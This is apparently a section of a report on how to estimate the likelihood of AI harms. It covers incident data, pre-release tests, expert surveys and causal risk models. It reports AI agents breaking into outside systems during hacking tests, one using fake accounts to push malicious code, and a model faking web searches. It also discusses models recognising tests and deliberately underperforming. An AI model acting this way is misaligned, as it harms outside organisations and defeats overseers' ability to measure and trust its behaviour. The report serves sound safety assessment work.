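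Few other AI systems have a measure of use as good as miles. For deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video made with AI, Abraham and colleagues used the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Bookmarks measure programmers' interest rather than use. Thousands of people could bookmark a tool without ever using it, and one fraudster could use it every day, so the result can't be read as harm per deepfake.

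*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, compares an index of incidents with an index of AI use and finds that incidents have fallen relative to use. It combines news reports with companies' own disclosures, and lists biases in both. Public interest in AI produces more reports as more people begin to use it, but journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. A company that spends more on detecting misuse will find more of it. According to the proposal, underreporting heavily dominates in the news-based data. If so, and if a growing share of incidents goes unreported, part of the apparent improvement may come from journalists paying less attention.

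Abraham and colleagues conclude that exact likelihoods cannot be determined under current reporting rules, and suggest that experts place each kind of harm in a broad phase, such as "rare" or "rapid expansion". They tried this for driverless cars by reading the incident reports. They could tell when Waymo and Cruise had started driving in California and when Cruise had stopped. They admit that these changes reflect how much the cars were driven and don't indicate whether the cars became more or less safe.

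Organisations that use AI systems often already have the missing denominators, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting them from these organisations' private audit data. The paper also separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure causes harm. It notes that measuring the first requires tests with known error rates or records of near misses, which are failures that someone caught in time. In the welfare example, the agency knows how many payments the system checked and could ask its officers to log every wrong flag they cancel. A journalist can find the wrongful debts that reached people but has no access to either number.

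### AI agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI found that its AI agents, programs that can carry out long computer tasks by themselves, had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems without authorisation during tests.

Leveson observed that people tend to call an event impossible when they can't think of a way for it to happen. AI agents have now broken out of tests and into someone else's computers, so nobody can call that impossible. But these cases don't show how often it happens. Four affected organisations would suggest a rate of one in 1,000 if developers had run 4,000 comparable tests, but one in a million if they had run four million. Those estimates are three rows apart in a risk matrix with tenfold likelihood bands.

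Even a complete list of tests wouldn't establish how likely an escape is, because someone would have to decide which tests were comparable. An agent with no internet connection had little chance to reach anyone, and an agent has more reason to try during a test of hacking skills than when asked to tidy a spreadsheet. Counting agents instead of tests would be worse, because one setup mistake could let hundreds of them out together. If a developer then improves its safeguards, the old rate no longer applies.

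The consequences are easier to estimate. Companies have dealt with human intruders for decades and know roughly what it costs to investigate a break-in, restore their systems and tell customers their data was stolen. An assessor can apply that experience to an intrusion by an AI agent, at least if the agent does much the same things once inside.

### When likelihood is the easier axis

Suppose the welfare agency also runs a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. To find out how often it gives false answers, the agency can have officers check 1,000 replies chosen at random from its logs. If 50 are false, the rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3.7% to 6.5%. This estimate is precise enough for almost any risk matrix, and the agency could have it within a few weeks of launch.

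The harm from a false answer is much harder to find. Some people will ignore the answer or ask someone else. Others may believe they don't qualify for a benefit and never apply, so the agency has no application or complaint to investigate. They may not know they have lost anything.

A similar gap appears in an estimate of how chatbots respond to people in distress. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated how many conversations each year involved a US user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They took OpenAI's figure for the share of its weekly users who have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (about 0.15%), and multiplied it by the estimated number of Americans using chatbots and by the share of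 replies that OpenAI's tests had classed as undesired.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesired reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with an undesired reply | 60% | 33% |
| Individual cases of harm found in the OECD's incident monitor | 1 | 3 |

This estimate of bad replies is probably too high, because OpenAI measured undesired replies in conversations it described as challenging, and a chatbot is likely to do better in ordinary ones. Mengesha and colleagues also assume that users of other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's users, and that those chatbots reply about as well as OpenAI's. They allow for an error of a factor of two in either direction, which may not be enough. An AI company could largely solve these problems by sampling and checking its own logs, if it can do so without violating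 its users' privacy.

More logs would help much less in counting the people harmed. The last row of the table comes from news reports, after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, so it is only a minimum. Dividing three cases by four million replies would give a tiny risk per reply, but the true number of people harmed could be far higher. It is also hard to tell what a reply caused. Someone already in crisis might have come to harm without it, and a log doesn't show what the user did after closing the window. Mengesha and colleagues add that a full account would have to subtract any harm that chatbots prevent.

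Whether likelihood or consequence is harder to assess depends partly on which event the assessor rates. The likelihood of an undesired reply can be measured, but its consequence ranges from nothing to a death. If the assessor instead rates a death that follows from a reply, the consequence is clear but the likelihood is almost unknown. In both cases, the uncertainty comes from not knowing the chance that a bad reply leads to harm.

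The same choice exists for driverless cars, but researchers can often trace an error to the injury it caused, because a crash happens at a known place and time and usually leaves a police report. A false answer about benefits might cost someone a year of payments without anyone linking the loss to the answer.

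## What tests before release say about likelihood

An agency can test its system before launch to find out how it fails before it issues wrongful debts. But a test only shows how the system behaves in the situations the testers chose. The likelihood of harm also depends on how often those situations arise and whether anything else stops the failure before it hurts someone.

### One factor in a product

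Suppose the welfare system's main weakness is irregular pay. The expected number of wrongful debts a year from this cause is

checks per year × share with irregular pay × chance of a wrong flag × chance that an officer misses it.

If the agency runs the system on past claims from people with irregular pay and it wrongly flags 20% of them, the agency has measured the third factor. With two million checks a year, of which 3% involve irregular pay, and officers who miss 5% of wrong flags, the system would produce 600 wrongful debts a year. With the same test result, it would produce 12 if only 0.3% of checks involved irregular pay and officers missed 1% of wrong flags.

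The welfare agency can measure the other factors fairly easily. It can look up how many people have irregular pay, and it can insert known errors into its officers' work to see how many they catch. The likelihood of deliberate misuse depends partly on how many people will try it, which no laboratory test measures.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe capability scores, which are results of tests of what a model can do, as inputs to a risk model, not its output. They note that these scores often leave out how attackers behave, whom they target and how an ability leads to harm. Yet they find that published estimates of AI risk mostly stop at measuring capabilities. Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to combine test results with usage data, incident reports and studies of how much AI helps people to cause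 harm.

### A trial with laboratory novices

One such study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial of whether AI models help beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. Of the 153 participants, all with little laboratory experience, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that stand in for parts of the process. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks.

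| | AI and internet | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the core sequence | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-culture task alone | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Nine successes are too few to show whether the groups differ. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. At the success rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

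After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62 (more than double). The trial is therefore compatible with AI making misuse more likely, having no effect, or even hindering it. The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%, and participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, which is some evidence of a real but modest effect.

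An assessor needs a baseline to turn this ratio into a likelihood, and the trial can't provide one. Suppose there were a 3% chance each year of a severe attack of this kind without AI, and the ratio for a typical task applied to the whole attack. The chance with AI would be 4.3%, with a range from 2.2% to 7.9%. On the 2024 Australian scale, most of that range is "rare" and the top is "unlikely", so the rating could be medium or high. With a baseline of 0.1%, the whole range would be "rare".

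Hong and colleagues paid their participants to attend, so their study also cannot show whether AI leads more people to attempt an attack. They gave participants an equipped laboratory, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain materials and set one up.

The result is also specific to the models of mid-2025. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for about the last two and a half weeks. All the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial is more informative about someone who has got around the filters. Hong and colleagues still warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. Newer models may give better help, and people may become better at using them. An assessor who applies the upper limit of 2.62 to a model from late 2026 is therefore assuming that neither the models' help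 nor people's skill has changed much.

### The 122 runs of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a different kind of evidence by accident. While it was testing how well AI agents could attack a simulated computer network, some of them acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across ten of the runs, and no evidence of real-world harm.

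| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5–14% |

The real uncertainty is greater than the last column shows, because the intervals assume that the runs were independent, which was not entirely true. Some agents found and reused material that earlier agents had left online, and AISI traced most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity.

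Even a precise figure would not be a deployment rate, because AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure the most the models could do. The task was a difficult hacking challenge that few ordinary users would set. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they could and couldn't do on the open internet.

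Most of these conditions probably raised the rate, but the instructions can't fully explain it, since agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Ordinary use could be riskier in some ways, for example if a company gives an agent access to its email and then stops checking what it does. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

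Another set of tests shows how much the conditions matter. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking tests and found the three break-ins it disclosed in July, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). That is about one run in 47,000. AISI's rate is nearly 4,000 times as high, even though Mythos 5 was involved in both. Anthropic's tests were supposed to have no internet connection, so a model could reach a real organisation only when someone had set up the test wrongly. The rate among those faulty tests would be much higher than one in 47,000. AISI also counted actions that fell well short of a break-in, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

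AISI's figure may not apply even to its own later tests. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI says it tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and changed how it designs them before resuming most of its testing around the start of October.

### Testing on real conversations

Developers can narrow the gap between test and deployment by testing a new model in situations taken from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for ChatGPT. They took real conversations with the previous model, removed its latest reply and everything after it, and had the new model write the reply instead. Another model then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about what the model had done. OpenAI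 used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, and later measured the forecast's accuracy by running the same checks on real conversations.

The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. In a matrix with tenfold bands, an error of that size moves a risk by one row at most. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the new method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, could be compared with the new method only for disallowed content, such as sexual material. For changes of the same size in that category, the new method was right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%.

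GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. This was their largest error for the model. They blame most of it on differences between the test environment and the real product, which they think they can largely fix.

They had also predicted that their method would do better than assuming the old model's rates would continue, but overall it didn't. Many rates hardly changed between versions, so the simple assumption worked well. It would presumably work less well for a novel system, but a novel system would also have no earlier conversations to reuse. The welfare agency could replay last year's payments through its new system because officers had already handled them, but for a service nobody has offered before,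 someone would have to invent the cases.

The method also usually misses very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including one, and if it includes none, the 3/*n* rule excludes only rates above three per million. Sampling difficult conversations more heavily and then correcting for it could help, but not if the failure depends on an ability that earlier models lacked, since nobody will have tried to use it.

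### When a model recognises the test

Estimating likelihood from tests before release assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

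Other models can also tell tests from real use, although less reliably on a more varied set of transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge transcripts of both kinds. It scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Scores ranged from 76% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

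A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unless prompted, or behave differently if it does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 openly available models, treats recognition and its effect on behaviour as separate questions. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which explicit reasoning about being tested could make models less likely to act covertly, and removing it could make them more likely to.

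A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 2% of the rest. If it classifies 99% of tests and 5% of real conversations as tests, much as GPT-5.2 did when asked, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 0.12%. The rate in real conversations will be 1.9%, about 16 times as high. Running more tests would make the testers more confident in the 0.12% figure without correcting the error.

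Tests can also overstate how likely a model is to behave badly. Li and colleagues point out that a model may do so in a test because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. This may have happened in the AISI runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one agent reasoned that a website it was using was probably real, but apparently concluded that the people it was dealing with were part of the exercise. AISI has not determined what the agent believed.

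Developers can check for this problem by counting how often a model's output mentions being tested. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer found that its model did this about as often in most safety tests as in ordinary use. That is mildly reassuring, but the developer acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. In all six models it studied, a simple classifier could use patterns of internal activity to tell test prompts from real ones better than chance. Reusing real conversations in tests seems to help more, since GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in OpenAI's simulations as in real use.

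### What tests can still establish

A test can be a poor guide to the rate of harm and still show which of two systems is safer. If a new version of the welfare system wrongly flags 10% of people with irregular pay instead of 20%, the number of wrongful debts from this cause will halve, whether it was 600 or 12. The agency doesn't need to know the other factors as long as they stay the same. (They might not, because officers may check less carefully once they come to trust the flags.)

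The 122 runs are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they go out of bounds. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent. The comparison would still be unfair if Mythos 5 had received more of the faulty instructions.

Rankings of models can also change from one test to another. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software-security company Socket, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 0%. But Socket points to independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on software developers, and argues that they undercut OpenAI's portrayal of Astra as far better behaved. An assessor who wants to know which model is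 safer for a particular job needs a test that resembles that job.

Large changes in ability are easier to interpret. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra the same tasks. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reports that success on the easy tasks rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra. An assessor who had judged an attack unlikely because the older model usually failed would have to reconsider, even without knowing how many people will attempt one.

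An apparent improvement in behaviour is harder to trust, because the newer model may only be better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests, though both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested.

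Tests can also rule out some events by showing that the system lacks the ability to cause them. Permissive test conditions help here, because a model that fails with its filters off and the internet available is unlikely to succeed under tighter restrictions. Developers use similar reasoning when they set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards.

Results from tests before release can go out of date quickly, and showing that a model is unlikely to succeed takes more failed attempts than one might expect. AISI uses a simulated break-in with 32 steps, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, the second model to do so. Had it failed all ten, the result would still have been compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. Li and colleagues add that a model may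 deliberately underperform, in which case its failures are weak evidence about its ability.

The welfare agency can rule out an event more dependably by giving the system no means of causing it. If only officers can issue debt notices, the system can't send one by itself, however capable the supplier's next model is. The agency would have to check that nobody has changed the system's permissions, but it wouldn't need to estimate how often the model would otherwise send one.

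## Expert surveys and causal models as substitutes for data

When an AI system has no track record and only partial test results, an assessor can still estimate the likelihood of harm using expert elicitation or a risk model. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probability judgements from specialists. A risk model is a step-by-step account of how a hazard leads to harm, with a probability or size attached to each step. Assessors often use the two together because most of the numbers in a risk model for AI have to come from experts.

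### The 2025 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. It ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

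The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause in the next five years. An expert might give 5 points to "negligible", 10 to "minor", 35 to "substantial", 30 to "severe" and 20 to "catastrophic". Unlike someone filling in a risk matrix, the expert doesn't have to choose a single consequence.

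"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparably large harm to things like democracy or privacy. Assuming governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with cost-effective safeguards |
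| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | at least 5% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could lead to mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" are races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

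The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far the averages might be from the truth. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". When forecasts are calibrated, about one in five of the events given a 20% chance happens, and nobody knows whether that is true of these experts' forecasts. Saeri and colleagues add that small changes to the definitions of harm could move a risk across the 10% line.

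A risk matrix would lose much of what the experts expressed. On the 2024 Australian scale, a chance between 5% and 30% is "unlikely", and all 24 risks fall in that band with or without the extra safeguards. If "catastrophic" counts as "severe", every risk gets a high rating. The ratings therefore can't rank the risks or show the effect of the safeguards, which the experts thought would nearly halve the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities.

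### Gaps in the harm bands

The experts had definitions of each level for ten types of harm. Two of the ten are shown here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | None or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
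| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

A financial loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level of the scale, so an expert who expected one had to round up to "catastrophic" or down to "severe". Saeri and colleagues created this gap on purpose. The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion, but people who tried out the survey thought that was too low, and some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They raised the threshold to $100 billion and decided that a sixth level would make the survey too demanding. The scale for property damage has the same gap, and there may be another in the scale for human rights, where "substantial" covers violations affecting thousands of people and "severe" starts at hundreds of thousands.

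The levels also compare money and lives inconsistently. The "severe" level starts at roughly 100 casualties or $100 million, which is $1 million per casualty. The "catastrophic" level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. Some experts may have given points to "catastrophic" because they expected large financial losses, while readers of the headline result imagine a million deaths.

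It is also unclear whether the experts should have added losses together. The question, as published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur" from a risk over five years. An expert could take this to mean harm from the largest single event or the total. A type of fraud that costs $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion in five years without any one incident that most people would call a catastrophe.

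When a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied. Robodebt, for example, would count as "severe" because the government wrongly collected hundreds of millions of dollars, although its known deaths alone would make it "substantial".

### Doubt about size and doubt about occurrence

The experts gave many points to the middle levels as well as to "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues take this to suggest that the experts are uncertain about how large the harm will be, not whether it will occur. That interpretation counts against a simple version of the claim that likelihood is harder to assess than consequence.

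However, occurrence was easy to estimate because the question covered a whole category of harm, anywhere in the world, over five years. Fraudsters already use AI, so the chance of at least some harm from AI-assisted fraud is practically 100%. An assessor of one new system has to estimate the chance that this particular system will cause harm, and the near-certainty that some AI system somewhere will do so doesn't help with that.

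Experts who are unsure how large a harm would be are also unsure how likely a harm of a given size is. The imaginary expert above gives a 95% chance of at least minor harm and a 20% chance of catastrophe. This expert could be described as confident that harm will occur but unsure of its consequence, or as unsure how likely a catastrophe is. The survey can't separate likelihood from consequence, because each answer is a probability for a given size of harm.

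The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic harm, the probability that also most affects the size of the risk. If the losses are financial, a 21.5% chance of losing at least $100 billion is an expected loss of at least $21.5 billion. That is more than twice the largest loss in the "severe" band.

### Experts' forecasting records

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because they thought generalist forecasters would lack the knowledge to distinguish 24 technical risks. They acknowledge that specialists may be less well calibrated. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. People who choose to answer a survey about AI risk may also be more worried about it than their colleagues.

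Earlier forecasting tournaments produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but one of them defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths rather than one million. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms. This gives their results limited support, because an order of magnitude below 20% is 2%, which on the Australian scale changes the likelihood from "unlikely" to "rare" and the rating of a severe harm from high to medium.

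There is also evidence of error in the other direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran one of the tournaments, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. This is only indirect evidence about how well experts forecast catastrophe. An expert could expect a new ability too late and still overestimate its harm, which also depends on who uses the ability and how well others defend themselves.

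The Delphi forecasts will be easier to judge in September 2030. If safeguards stay as they were, the experts' average probabilities imply that about 2.5 of the 24 risks should reach the catastrophic level by then. This expected number is the sum of those probabilities, with 10% or 5% used as a minimum where the exact figure isn't given above, so it doesn't depend on whether the risks are related.

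It is less clear how much five years without any of these catastrophes would show. If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of that outcome would be at most 7%, so it would be strong evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. But if one underlying event, such as a sudden jump in AI abilities, would trigger most of the catastrophes together, the chance could be as high as 78.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to calculate it from the separate figures.

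### How a risk model works

A risk model shows which part of the path to harm experts are worried about, which a survey answer such as 21.5% doesn't. Touzet and colleagues divide risk modeling into scenario building, which sets out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns a probability to each step and a size to the harm. They argue for doing both, because probabilities alone leave out parts of the risk and scenarios alone don't help anyone weigh costs against benefits.

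Nuclear engineers have long used a form of causal modeling called probabilistic risk assessment. They trace the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor core and combine the probabilities of the steps. Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted the method to AI.

For misuse, they suggest multiplying three probabilities, according to Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*:

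P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it).

Multiplying invented values of 50%, 1% and 10% gives 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Pre-release tests mostly inform the first factor. The formula also leaves out accidents, so it would be no use for the welfare system, which can issue wrongful debts without anyone misusing it.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation SaferAI, use more detailed chains of steps. They multiply how often people attempt harm by the probability that every step succeeds and by the resulting damage. They first estimate each factor without AI, then ask how it would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular test problems.

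### A ransomware attack in six steps

SaferAI and its collaborators applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a criminal group of about ten people attacks small and medium-sized companies. The group enters through a known weakness in a public web application or device, copies and encrypts the company's data, and demands a ransom averaging about $100,000. These are the estimates without AI for the six steps that experts later reassessed, with the running product in the last column.

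| Step | Chance of success, given the previous step | Chance of getting this far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enter the network | 60% | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 30% |
| Gain higher access rights | 70% | 21% |
| Move to other machines | 65% | 13.7% |
| Encrypt the data | 80% | 10.9% |
| Get paid | about 30% | 3.3% |

The full model includes a few other steps that nearly always succeed, so the true product is slightly lower. Suppose 100 such groups each attack 20 companies a year. Of the 2,000 attempts, about 218 would end with encrypted data and 66 with ransom payments, totaling $6.6 million. Companies that refuse to pay would still have to rebuild their systems.

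Small improvements compound in such a chain. If AI made each of the first five steps succeed 10% more often (raising a 60% success rate to 66%, for example), the number of companies with encrypted data would rise by 61%, even though no single change would look alarming in a test.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would change each factor of this model. Each gave 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and each estimate included a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the cost of an attack, than about the probability that a step would succeed. Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If every step in the table always succeeded, payments would rise about thirtyfold, but the number of attackers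 and the damage have no such simple limit.

This result only partly supports the idea that likelihood is harder to assess than consequence. Experts also found it hard to estimate the damage from an attack, which is the consequence. Across the nine models, the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage contributed similarly to the uncertainty in the total. But three of these four factors belong to likelihood, so together they probably account for more of the uncertainty than damage does.

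Even the figures for attacks without AI are poorly supported. Attackers rarely reveal their failed attempts, and some companies hide successful attacks to protect their reputation. The total number of attempts is therefore unknown, so the success rate of a step lacks a denominator, just as a list of AI incidents does.

### When an AI model stands in for the experts

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware, because the process takes weeks or months. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five specialists, such as a malware engineer and an intelligence analyst. They also compared its answers with the experts' on the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 15% of the experts' figures, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The two estimates of how much AI would increase the total risk could differ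 more than tenfold.

Two of the nine models, one of ransomware attacks on large companies and one of espionage by states, gave the odd result that the AI systems of late 2025 would reduce the risk. Claude's explanations suggested that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues think a second cause was that Claude often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which can lower an average even if nothing else changes. If an attack has a 90% chance of costing $100,000 and a 10% chance of costing $10 million, its average cost is $1.09 million, but an estimator who leaves out the expensive case will put it at $100,000. In a risk model, this mistake would look like a large safety benefit from AI.

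Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers can get around the AI developer's safeguards, and they don't model improvements in companies' defences. They describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as finding which step of an attack AI helps most.

### How errors multiply

The result of a model with several uncertain steps can be much more uncertain than any single step. Suppose a disaster requires five steps, and an assessor's best estimate is that each has a 10% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The best estimate for the disaster is then 1 in 100,000. But the assessor's estimate for each step could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, so each chance could be from about 3.3% to 30%.

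If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the spread of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of 3^√5, or about 12, either way. If all five errors are in the same direction, none cancel and the factor is 3⁵, or 243. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 70.

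| Errors in the five steps | Uncertainty either way | Range for the disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | about 12 times | 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 8,600 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | about 70 times | 1 in 7 million to 1 in 1,400 |
| All in the same direction | 243 times | 1 in 24 million to 1 in 410 |

The calculation treats each factor of 3 as an interval with the same confidence level, such as 90%, and assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It suits steps with low probabilities, but the 60% chance in the ransomware model can't be three times too low, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

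Errors in estimates about AI are likely to be in the same direction. An expert who overestimates what the next model can do will probably overestimate its help with every step of an attack. When Murray and colleagues simulated their cyber models, they took all the values for each run from one expert, so that an optimist's estimates weren't mixed with a pessimist's. This is a good way to preserve the correlation within each expert's answers, but it can't correct a mistake that the whole group shares.

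The steps can also be related, which is a separate problem from errors in estimating them. Suppose an attack has five steps, each of which works 90% of the time against careless companies and 30% of the time against careful ones. If half of all companies are careless, each step works 60% of the time on average, and multiplying the five averages gives a 7.8% chance that the attack succeeds. The correct figure is 29.6%, nearly four times as high, because an attacker who gets past the first step has probably found a careless company. To allow for this, Murray and colleagues asked their experts for the chance of each step succeeding given that the previous one had. Touzet and colleagues criticize published estimates of AI risk for tending to overlook this dependence.

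### Coarse bands and false precision

A critic could object that reporting the product of six guesses as 3.3% makes it look like a measurement, and Wisakanto and colleagues largely accept this point. For new or very rare events, they recommend placing likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of seeking an exact probability.

Bands represent what the assessor knows more accurately, but they can still imply too much precision. A tenfold band extends about 3.2 times either way from its middle, which nearly matches the uncertainty in each step of the five-step example. An assessor could put each of the five steps in its correct tenfold band and still know only that the chance of disaster lies somewhere in a 100,000-fold range. Marking a single band for the final result would then also be false precision.

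The case for exact numbers is that they make mistakes easier to find. Two assessors who both call an attack "possible" may not realise they disagree. If one estimates that attackers enter the network 60% of the time and the other estimates 6%, they know which step to investigate. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong, whereas a predicted tenfold increase can be compared with the next year's losses.

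In practice, there is still little data to compare with. The methodology paper mentions biological weapons as a partial exception, because the lack of recent attacks limits how high the yearly chance can be. But by the formula for a clean record, 20 years without an attack would rule out only a yearly chance above 14%.

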